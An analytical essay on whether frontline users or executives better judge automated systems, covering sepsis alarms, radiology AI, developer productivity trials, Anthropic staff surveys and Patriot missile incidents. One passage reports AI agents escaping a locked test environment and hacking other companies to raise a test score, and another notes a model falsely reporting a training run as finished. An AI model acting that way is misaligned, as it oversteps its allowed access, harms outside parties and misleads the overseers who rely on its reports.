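None of these surveys mentions AI, but they show that hospital executives tend to have a more positive view of the workplace in which nurses will use an AI tool. An executive who does not know that nurses are afraid to report mistakes might also not know that they have started ignoring an alarm. Even so, an executive who misjudges the staff may still judge the software correctly.

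### What a sepsis alarm does

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection that can damage organs and kill. It is treatable, especially if doctors catch it early, but it is hard to recognize as it develops. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it.

A sepsis alarm is a program that repeatedly calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from their electronic record and alerts staff when the risk score passes a threshold. It sends alerts without anyone's approval, but people decide how to respond, so it has much less autonomy than a system like Auto-GCAS. It can fail by missing a patient with sepsis, or by raising so many false alarms that staff ignore the real ones.

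The best-known sepsis alarm comes from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health record software. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. It scored each patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported its accuracy as an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

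Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital system in 2018 and 2019 and got an AUC of only 0.63. According to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis, or 67 percent. It raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays, but only 12 percent of flagged patients developed sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight of them to find one case.

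Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed mainly about what the model was supposed to predict. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and it had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it. The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could get credit for predicting sepsis that clinicians were already treating. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh criticized Epic's definition as not useful to hospitals or patients, but he did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

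Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The chosen threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and it does not affect the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would also have made the model miss more cases than the 67 percent it already missed.

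Epic's other point was stronger. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and it might have saved some of them. But it flagged patients in 6,971 hospital stays in total, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each of those 183. A hospital could reasonably think that worthwhile if each check takes a minute, but not if it takes half an hour.

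### What has changed since 2021

Later tests of the first version support the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65. AUCs at individual sites ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

Patel and colleagues also checked Epic's other models. For a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate, outside researchers got 0.79 and Epic got 0.80. For one that predicts which patients are near the end of life, outside researchers got 0.76 and Epic got 0.89. A manager therefore can't correct for a vendor's optimism by subtracting the same amount from every figure.

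In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune with their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems where the first version was still running silently. The researchers set both versions' thresholds to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

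| Measure | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 1, four systems | Version 2, four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% | 60% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for it, so an executive who believed that figure would have been about right this time. The new version can still miss patients who are already very ill when they arrive, because it is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases for this reason.

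By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organizations still had the first. Wong and colleagues add that health systems commonly adopt tools like this without testing them on their own patients. This is the closest the evidence here comes to showing that decision makers trust medical AI too much, but it is indirect. A hospital may skip the test because it lacks money or data analysts, not because anyone is sure of the result.

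### One alarm with two very different scores

Managers and nurses could disagree about the new version even if both had the facts right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they judged each of the model's predictions separately.

The difference arises because the model scores the same patient repeatedly. A stay can count as a success if the score passes the threshold at some point before sepsis begins. But staff may get an alert each time the score is high, and most of those alerts do not come shortly before sepsis. Of the flagged patients, 14.5 percent developed sepsis, but only about 4 percent of individual alerts were right.

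An executive comparing products will probably see the first kind of figure, while a nurse on a twelve-hour shift experiences something closer to the second. They could both be right if the executive called the model excellent and the nurse called it a nuisance. Hospitals can reduce the nuisance by silencing repeat alerts for the same patient for eight hours, as Wong and colleagues suggest, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

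Nurses also have an incomplete view of the model's errors. They notice a false alarm because they go to the patient and find nothing wrong. When the model misses a patient, there is no alert, and the nurse may never learn that there should have been one. The Michigan researchers had to go through the records of tens of thousands of hospital stays to count the misses. So neither a nurse's shifts nor a vendor's brochure would have revealed the first version's worst fault, which was that it missed two thirds of cases.

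These studies examined the alarm, but none asked nurses or executives how much they trusted Epic's model. Seeing different figures could plausibly explain why the two groups would disagree, but nobody has measured whether they do.

### The nurses who made an alarm work

Hands-on users had a different role in Sepsis Watch, an alarm at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. In 2016, the health system's leaders assembled statisticians, data scientists, engineers and clinicians to build it, according to Sendak, of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. It went live in November 2018.

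In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins followed the introduction of an AI tool that scores patients' risk in the emergency department. Rapid response nurses did much of the work of running it and passed the scores on to doctors. This upset the usual order, since nurses were now telling doctors which patients to worry about based on a computer's output. The nurses had to work out how to bring up a score without seeming to challenge the doctor's judgment. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how they also drew on what they knew about the team's schedules.

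Doctors were sometimes indifferent or suspicious. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, said in the magazine feature *AI Can Help Patients* that when doctors asked why the AI had picked out a patient, "I wouldn’t have a good answer because it’s based on an algorithm." The feature gives the nurses much of the credit for keeping Sepsis Watch in use.

Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because it mends the working relationships that a new tool disrupts. They say it is often hidden and undervalued. In *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, Elish (2018) had already argued that hype about AI draws attention to the spectacular and away from the ordinary work that a new tool depends on.

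It is less clear how much of this work Duke's managers saw. The researchers call it "hidden", but that is not a measurement of what any executive knew. At least one manager on the project knew a good deal about it. William Ratliff, who managed innovation programs at Duke, gave a public talk with Sarro about the nurses' part in the project. Managers further away may have known less. The software includes a tool for tracking performance and use in real time, but a chart of how quickly patients got treatment would not show how a nurse had persuaded a doctor to start it.

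The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built Sepsis Watch, reports that Duke doubled its score on a standard measure of prompt sepsis treatment after the launch. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, and the alarm, the nurses' phone calls and the extra attention to sepsis all began together. An executive at another hospital who read the result and bought only the software could be disappointed. The executive might have had good reason to trust the model itself, but would have overlooked the people who made it useful.

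Sepsis Watch does not fit the claim that doubt grows with hands-on use. The nurses used the app and spoke up for it, while many of the doubts came from doctors who heard about its scores secondhand. The doctors also outranked the nurses, so the more senior group was more skeptical. But the doctors were still close to the patient, and a doctor who gives unnecessary treatment because of a false alarm has to answer for it.

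This evidence may not generalize. It comes from one hospital system, and nurses who disliked the tool were perhaps less likely to give talks about it. Elish also worked closely with the developers and co-wrote their account of the project, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). That gave her good access but made her less of an outsider than Lahsen was among the climate modelers.

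### Three radiology departments, one hospital

Hands-on users in the same job can react to AI quite differently. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments at a major American hospital. One department used AI to look for breast cancer, one to look for lung cancer, and one to estimate the age of children's bones from X-rays. In all three, the AI often disagreed with the radiologist's first judgment without giving a reason, which made the radiologists less certain of the diagnosis.

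Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results to improve their own judgments. They developed ways of questioning a result and working out how it related to what they could see. This took a lot of time, and they were already overworked. In the other two departments, radiologists either routinely ignored the AI or accepted its answer without much thought, which can lead to algorithm aversion and automation bias, respectively.

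These radiologists had the same profession, the same employer and direct experience of AI, so distance from use can't explain why they treated it so differently. The tools and diagnoses also differed, so the study can't show that the lung cancer radiologists valued the AI because they questioned it. They may have questioned it because it was worth the effort. A survey that averaged all three departments into one figure for "radiologists' trust in AI" would not have accurately described any of them.

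The same researchers also studied managers at a leading American hospital who were deciding whether to adopt five radiology tools. Over more than 11 months, the researchers did 22 interviews and sat in on vendor presentations, conferences and 31 detailed evaluation meetings (Smith School of Business' *With AI Its Still a Buyer Beware World*). These managers were careful buyers, but the researchers think thousands of other organizations adopt AI without enough checking.

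Even careful managers can test a tool against the wrong standard. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, warn against evaluating AI by how well it matches experts' recorded answers, known as the ground truth. A model can score high by agreeing with records that are a poor guide to who was ill. Epic's billing codes had this problem. The people most likely to notice it are those who know how such records are made, including the doctors and nurses who fill them in.

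In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton confidently predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* notes that the number of radiologists is still growing, although AI now matches or exceeds their performance. Hinton's prediction was therefore much more accurate about the technology than about the job, as one would expect of someone who knew how the systems worked but did not have to use them in a hospital.

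### How to ask nurses and executives about the same alarm

Researchers have already surveyed executives, doctors and nurses at dozens of hospitals using the same questions about safety climate. They could do the same for a sepsis alarm and compare the answers with the hospital's records of how the alarm has performed. The safety-climate surveys allowed no such comparison, because nobody knows the correct answer to whether a hospital takes safety seriously enough.

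Researchers could ask everyone at a hospital how many of the next 100 patients flagged by the alarm will have sepsis. In the test by Wong and colleagues, the right answer was 13 at one health system and 26 at another. Researchers could also ask how many of the next 100 patients with sepsis the alarm will miss, which was 40 at the threshold used in that test. The answers would show whose confidence was better calibrated.

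Nurses might well do better on the first question, since they see the false alarms, and everybody might do badly on the second. Whoever runs the survey should not have a stake in the result. A nurses' union has reason to emphasize the risks of AI, and a company that sells it has reason to emphasize the benefits. If the union surveyed the nurses and the company surveyed the executives, the results could easily show a large gap even if both groups would have answered the same questions the same way.

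## Do AI company staff trust their systems less than their leaders do?

AI company staff are cautious about what they hand over to AI agents, but nobody seems to have published a survey in which they and their leaders answered the same questions. Some evidence also goes against the usual claim that leaders trust the systems more than staff do. Several chief executives have said that AI development may need to slow down. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a few engineers have rated a new model as more capable than the company officially concluded it was.

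Staff at AI companies both build the systems and use them, so the certainty trough makes no clear prediction for them. Confidence in a system's abilities can also lower trust in it, because someone who expects an agent to do a researcher's job well may fear what it could do without supervision.

### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

The most careful test of whether programmers can judge their own AI tools took place outside the AI companies and used tools that are now out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they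 mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before each task, the developers predicted how long it would take with and without AI. After the study, they estimated how much AI had helped. METR also described the study to outside experts and offered to pay them more for more accurate forecasts.

| Who | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | 39% less |
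| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, forecast | 24% less |
| The developers, looking back | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The experts, who were not doing the work, expected much more from AI than the developers did, which seems to support the claim about distance. But some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies and may well have known the models better than the developers, fewer than half of whom had used Cursor before. The experts did lack experience of these particular projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers said that the AI did worse in such large projects and lacked the knowledge of the code that they themselves had built up over years.

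After months of working on tasks with and without AI, the developers had lowered their estimate of the time AI saved by only four percentage points, and it was still 39 points from the measured result. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell which tasks would be long, but they didn't notice that AI was making them longer. To notice that, a developer would have to do the same task both with and without AI, which people don't normally do at work.

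The estimate is imprecise, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to smaller or less familiar projects, or to later models.

### What happened with newer tools

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the original developers took an estimated 18 percent less time when they could use AI, and the new ones 4 percent less. Both estimates are uncertain and consistent with a slowdown of up to 9 percent.

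METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The missing people and tasks are probably those AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely to be larger.

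Developers may also have become better judges of when AI helps. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks for which developers had predicted a large benefit. Their forecasts therefore pointed in the right direction, although 12 percent would still disappoint a developer who expected to save much more time.

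Developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they want to use it, but not that they would rely on its output without checking it. It is also weak evidence about productivity, since people may prefer a tool that makes work less tiring even if it saves no time. Still, these hands-on users became less willing to give up the tools as the tools improved, which doesn't look like growing distrust.

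In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 48 founders and managers. Typical respondents thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording, and three times as fast. People who used AI more reported larger gains. This could mean that practice makes AI more useful, or that people who find it useful use it more.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans toward the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and had corrected their estimates, though it also considers that they may have overcorrected or do different kinds of work. If the first explanation is right, learning about the trial tempered their confidence more than months of using the tools had tempered that of the developers in it. Their actual gains may not have been small, however. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for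 estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI judge estimated that seven staff members' tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. The paper treats even this as a rough upper limit on the real benefit.

METR recommends that AI companies question managers or productivity researchers rather than the people who do the coding. Managers already have to decide whether spending on AI is worthwhile, so METR reasons that they may give less biased answers about its value. The claim that distance from hands-on use predicts confidence seems to imply the opposite advice.

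Managers may also see costs that individual developers don't, such as the time colleagues spend checking their code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Individual developers got more done, but code review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster. However, the review wrongly states that METR's second experiment left the original developers' result almost unchanged, apparently because it treats an 18 percent speedup as a slowdown.

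### How much Anthropic's staff hand over

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and thought it made them 50 percent more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work to it.

That answer is less precise than it sounds. The choices on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* were bands of 20 percentage points, at least for the same question about the year ahead, so someone who could delegate nothing would have chosen the same band as someone who could delegate a fifth of the job. Staff also disagreed about whether "fully" meant that work needed no checking or only a light check.

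In interviews, staff described handing over tasks that were dull or easy to check and keeping those that required taste or knowledge of the company. Many trusted Claude with more work as they gained experience. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps first for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. But experience also taught people which problems to look for. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that a less experienced person would have missed.

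Usage records suggest that staff came to trust Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions it took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 on average, and the number of times people stepped in fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per session. The models also improved over that period, so staff could have relied on Claude more without becoming less careful.

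The survey wasn't anonymous, and all the respondents worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have made their answers too positive. Their reluctance to delegate is more believable as a result, since they had little reason to understate what Claude could do.

Anthropic's customers may be more confident. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 33 percent thought AI could handle 30 to 60 percent of their tasks, 14 percent thought it could handle 60 to 90 percent, and about 4 percent thought it could do their whole job (The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*). About half of users therefore put the figure at 30 percent or more, a weaker result than the headline suggests. If these users know less about how Claude works than the people who build it, the difference fits MacKenzie's idea that makers are more doubtful than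 users. But users might still want to check AI's work on tasks they think it could handle, and most of them don't do research at an AI company.

None of this evidence compares staff with their leaders, because Anthropic didn't publish separate answers for managers or ask its executives how much of the engineers' work they thought Claude could take over.

### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

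Anthropic has also used staff opinions to help decide how dangerous a new model is. Under its safety policy, a model crosses a threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The company must then make a detailed case that it has addressed the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic used to rely on automated tests to show that its models were below this threshold, but the models began to pass them, so it started asking staff. It published their answers in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks.

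| Model | Staff who answered | First answers about replacing a junior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly among the heaviest users | None said it fully could; 2 said it nearly could |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of jobs | 2 said it already could; 3 said it probably could within three months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 said it already could; 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months |

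For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had 18 staff spend more than two hours each trying the model on their own research tasks. Anthropic decided it could rule out the threshold if fewer than half of them thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the typical person was less than three times as productive with it. The results were well below both limits. But under this rule, Anthropic could still have ruled out the threshold if eight of the 18 had said the model could replace a junior researcher.

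Anthropic asked the 16 respondents whether better tools and supporting software would give Opus 4.6 a more than 50 percent chance of being a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five said that this was likely or had already happened. Anthropic contacted those five, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. It reported that all of them had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card therefore gives the result as 0 of 16 and describes it as the main basis for the company's conclusion. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, were responsible for the final decision.

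METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the survey weak. The most doubtful answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 percent chance, so a person who thought the chance was 49 percent would have counted as evidence of safety. Staff knew that their answers would help decide whether the model crossed the threshold, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, five in all, and one of them never directly gave the answer that Anthropic attributed to all five.

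METR agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it relied partly on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, months after the release, that the model had automated a field of research. It saw no sign in Anthropic's summaries that the company had strongly pressured the five. METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish the review, but it reports that Anthropic removed nothing.

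Sixteen people are too few to support a claim about the whole staff. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had said no from the start, as many as one in six of their colleagues might have said yes. The follow-up may not have been necessary. Five out of 16 is less than half, and people typically thought the model had doubled their productivity, so the first answers would have satisfied the rule Anthropic had used for Opus 4.5.

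For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published its staff's first answers without following up, though it suspected that talking to them would have lowered the numbers. Staff now thought the model made them about four times as productive. The Responsible Scaling Officer judged, from talking to employees and observing their work, that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic also checked several early staff reports that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case, the contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought.

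In these surveys, a minority of hands-on users were more confident in the model than the officials who made the decision. The officials may have been right, since they could compare many people's experiences and check the most exciting claims. But they also had a reason to prefer a low estimate, because a high one would have created more obligations for the company. An executive who is selling a model has the opposite incentive. Anthropic reduced the officials' conflict of interest somewhat by promising a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 whether or not it had crossed the threshold.

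The share of staff who expected a replacement hardly changed between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, although the newer model did better on most of Anthropic's research tests. The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion, but people may come to think a junior researcher's job demands more as they watch a model master parts of it.

### The estimate that Claude leads a quarter of the research

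In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's models rather than its staff.

The figure is higher than the 0 to 20 percent of their work that most staff had said they could fully delegate a year earlier, but this doesn't show that the company is more confident than its staff. The models improved a lot over that year, and leading a piece of work is different from doing it without supervision. An engineer who lets Claude plan and run an experiment but reads every result might rate Claude as the leader and still say that none of the work was fully delegated.

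Models may also be poor judges of how much other models have done. They can rate far more work than people have time to read, and their ratings aren't swayed by what a manager will think, but if they rely on an agent's own account of its work, they may repeat its mistakes. The Mythos Preview system card describes a case in which the model mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished, an error the user noticed. To check the 26 percent, Anthropic could pick projects at random and ask the researchers on each one who had led it, without showing them the model's rating.

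Anthropic tested Claude's judgment more directly by comparing it with a researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions, when someone had to choose the next step. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This supports the idea that Claude was taking on more of the work of leading a project, though it can't confirm any particular percentage.

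### A letter that chief executives also supported

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people at companies that build the most advanced models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A few days later it had 1,324.

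Many of the bosses signed the letter too, so it is hard to read as a warning from workers to overconfident leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed on the first day, and Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the others. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, predicting that AI development may at some point become so fast that "the world will need to pace" it (statement reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In an earlier report on AI that helps to build its successors, Anthropic had similarly favored having the option to slow or temporarily pause development (The Decoder).

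A recent accident had alarmed leaders too. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Altman later said development might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. He was not using the agents when they escaped, so the failure seems to have reduced his trust without hands-on experience of it, as the Patriot's failure at Dhahran must have done for officials in Washington.

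In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. If anything, these leaders went further than the employees, who asked in their letter only for the means to slow down.

None of this proves that leaders and staff agree. The signers chose to sign under their own names, and we don't know what share they were of the people who could have signed. Someone who didn't sign may have been unworried, afraid of annoying a manager or opposed to government involvement. Signing also meant different things depending on a person's position. An engineer could hope to influence an employer, while a chief executive who wants every company to slow down together isn't offering to slow down alone. Leaders may also gain from seeming responsible or from calling their products powerful.

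The letter is no better as a measure of confidence in AI. People who think AI agents don't work have little reason to ask for a way to slow them down. The signers seem to have worried that AI will soon be very good at AI research, which implies that they were confident in its abilities but didn't trust what would follow. Staff and executives could still disagree, for example if staff expected another escape within months and executives thought it unlikely. To find out, researchers would have to ask each group for a probability, preferably in an anonymous survey.

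### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a "supply chain risk". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the military was also pressing other companies to loosen their restrictions, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

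The dispute looks like an example of the certainty trough. The maker of the technology was more cautious, while a large customer, whose AI strategy treats moving too slowly as the greater risk, wanted fewer limits. The missile engineers MacKenzie studied had roughly the same relationship with the officers who planned around their missiles.

But the trough describes how certain people are that a technology works, and this dispute was partly about what the technology should be used for. A company might refuse to supply autonomous weapons because its models would make fatal mistakes, which is the kind of doubt the trough predicts in makers. It might also refuse because it thinks a person should always make the decision to kill, an objection that greater accuracy wouldn't remove. The difference is clearer with mass surveillance, whose opponents would worry more about a system that worked perfectly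 than about one that didn't.

The Pentagon's position is just as hard to interpret. Officials could want a restriction removed because they are sure the model is reliable enough, or because they don't think a supplier should decide how the military fights. An official with the second view might never intend to let Claude choose a target. The soldiers who would have to stand near the weapon also didn't negotiate the contract.

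OpenAI and Google also fit the theory poorly. They build the same kind of models as Anthropic, so if building models caused the doubt, their leaders should have been about as reluctant as Anthropic's. The three companies chose differently, which suggests that policy and business mattered more than closeness to design.

The clearest sign of a difference between staff and leaders comes from Google and OpenAI, where nearly 1,000 employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist the military's pressure. The signers publicly opposed concessions that their leaders were reportedly discussing, which fits the usual story of worried workers and willing bosses better than anything in "Pacing the Frontier" does. But the disagreement was about which uses to allow, and the signers may have agreed with their executives about how often a model would misidentify a target.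 Most had presumably never operated a weapon, so their objections don't count as operators' doubts.

### Engineers who raise concerns

Interviews with engineers suggest why open letters and company surveys may miss a good deal of doubt. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen et al., 2023) collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees, across five continents and several kinds of employer. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an entire industry should exist, and included military uses and surveillance. Even engineers with relatively strong positions often lacked the power to resolve their concerns, and some couldn't afford to risk their jobs.

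Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied people in technology companies whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention when everyone else was trying to launch a product, and to express their concerns in the metrics that the company rewarded. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they depended on. Raising problems was therefore personally risky for them, even though their employers had hired them to do it.

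Both studies found limits on what staff could do about their concerns, but neither showed that staff trusted the technology less than executives did. The studies weren't designed to compare the two groups' confidence in a particular system, and people who agree to discuss ethics with a researcher probably have more concerns than their colleagues. But the findings suggest that, as at Boeing, a lack of complaints doesn't show that engineers trust a system.

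Both studies also predate the agents that now write most of the code at Anthropic. The 53 interviews from August 2025 are more recent and cover daily work with an agent in detail, including people's fears of losing their skills or automating themselves out of a job. However, the interviewers were Anthropic employees too, so an engineer might freely tell them that Claude writes clumsy code but be more reluctant to mention that a manager had ignored a warning about it.

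## Are hands-on users better judges of when to trust a system?

Hands-on users are often better at noticing a problem in a particular case, but not reliably better at knowing how far to trust a system overall. They may never find out about many of its errors, and they can stop checking a system because it nearly always works. In Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile crews trusted the system too much, and so did the leaders who decided how to train them.

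### How to tell who is right

Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 cases correctly. Ana accepts every answer. Ben rejects 20 of the right answers but catches 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Suppose also that Ben makes an error whenever he rejects a right answer, and that he replaces every wrong answer he catches with the right one.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 20 |
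| Total errors | 10 | 22 |
| Total cost if accepting a wrong answer costs ten times as much as rejecting a right one | 100 | 40 |

Ana does better if all errors are equally bad, but Ben does much better if accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as other errors. They tie when it is two and a half times as bad. So which of them handles the system better depends on how bad each kind of error is.

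The ranking also depends on where people use the system. If conditions are harder and the system is right in only 60 of 100 cases, but Ben rejects the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, Ana makes 40 errors and Ben about 21. Ben then ranks higher even if all errors are equally serious.

Counting errors doesn't show what either of them believes. Ana may think the system is right 90 percent of the time and checking isn't worth the trouble, in which case her confidence is well calibrated. Or she may think it is never wrong. A researcher can find out by asking her how likely each answer is to be right. If she is well calibrated, the answers she gives a 70 percent chance will be right about 70 percent of the time.

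But someone who says "90 percent" every time is also well calibrated, even though they can't tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance on AI, therefore uses a stricter standard that requires people to distinguish right advice from wrong and act on the difference. By this standard, Ana is only complying with an accurate system. Ben does somewhat better, because 8 of the 28 answers he rejected were wrong, compared with about 3 in a random 28.

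Researchers usually measure reliance by how often people switch to a system's advice, as in the aircraft experiment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. It measures over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people switched to, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that they didn't. When the two agree from the start, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Reliance is therefore hard to measure at work, where people often see the advice before recording their own opinion.

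People who are good at a task can still misjudge when to trust a machine that helps with it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from two AIs. Strong teams tended to reject too much good advice, while weak teams tended to accept too much bad advice, so teams of middling ability balanced the two errors best.

### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and similar systems, helped study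 Patriot before it entered service in 1984. In its guidance at that time, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to make every decision.

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The electronic equipment that should have identified the plane as friendly had also failed. According to the British inquiry, quoted in *Machine Failing* (2024), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

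Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before the system fired. On April 2, radar interference made the system show a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot. The officer either didn't know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. Commanders had tried to add human control, but the person exercising it didn't understand the system well enough.

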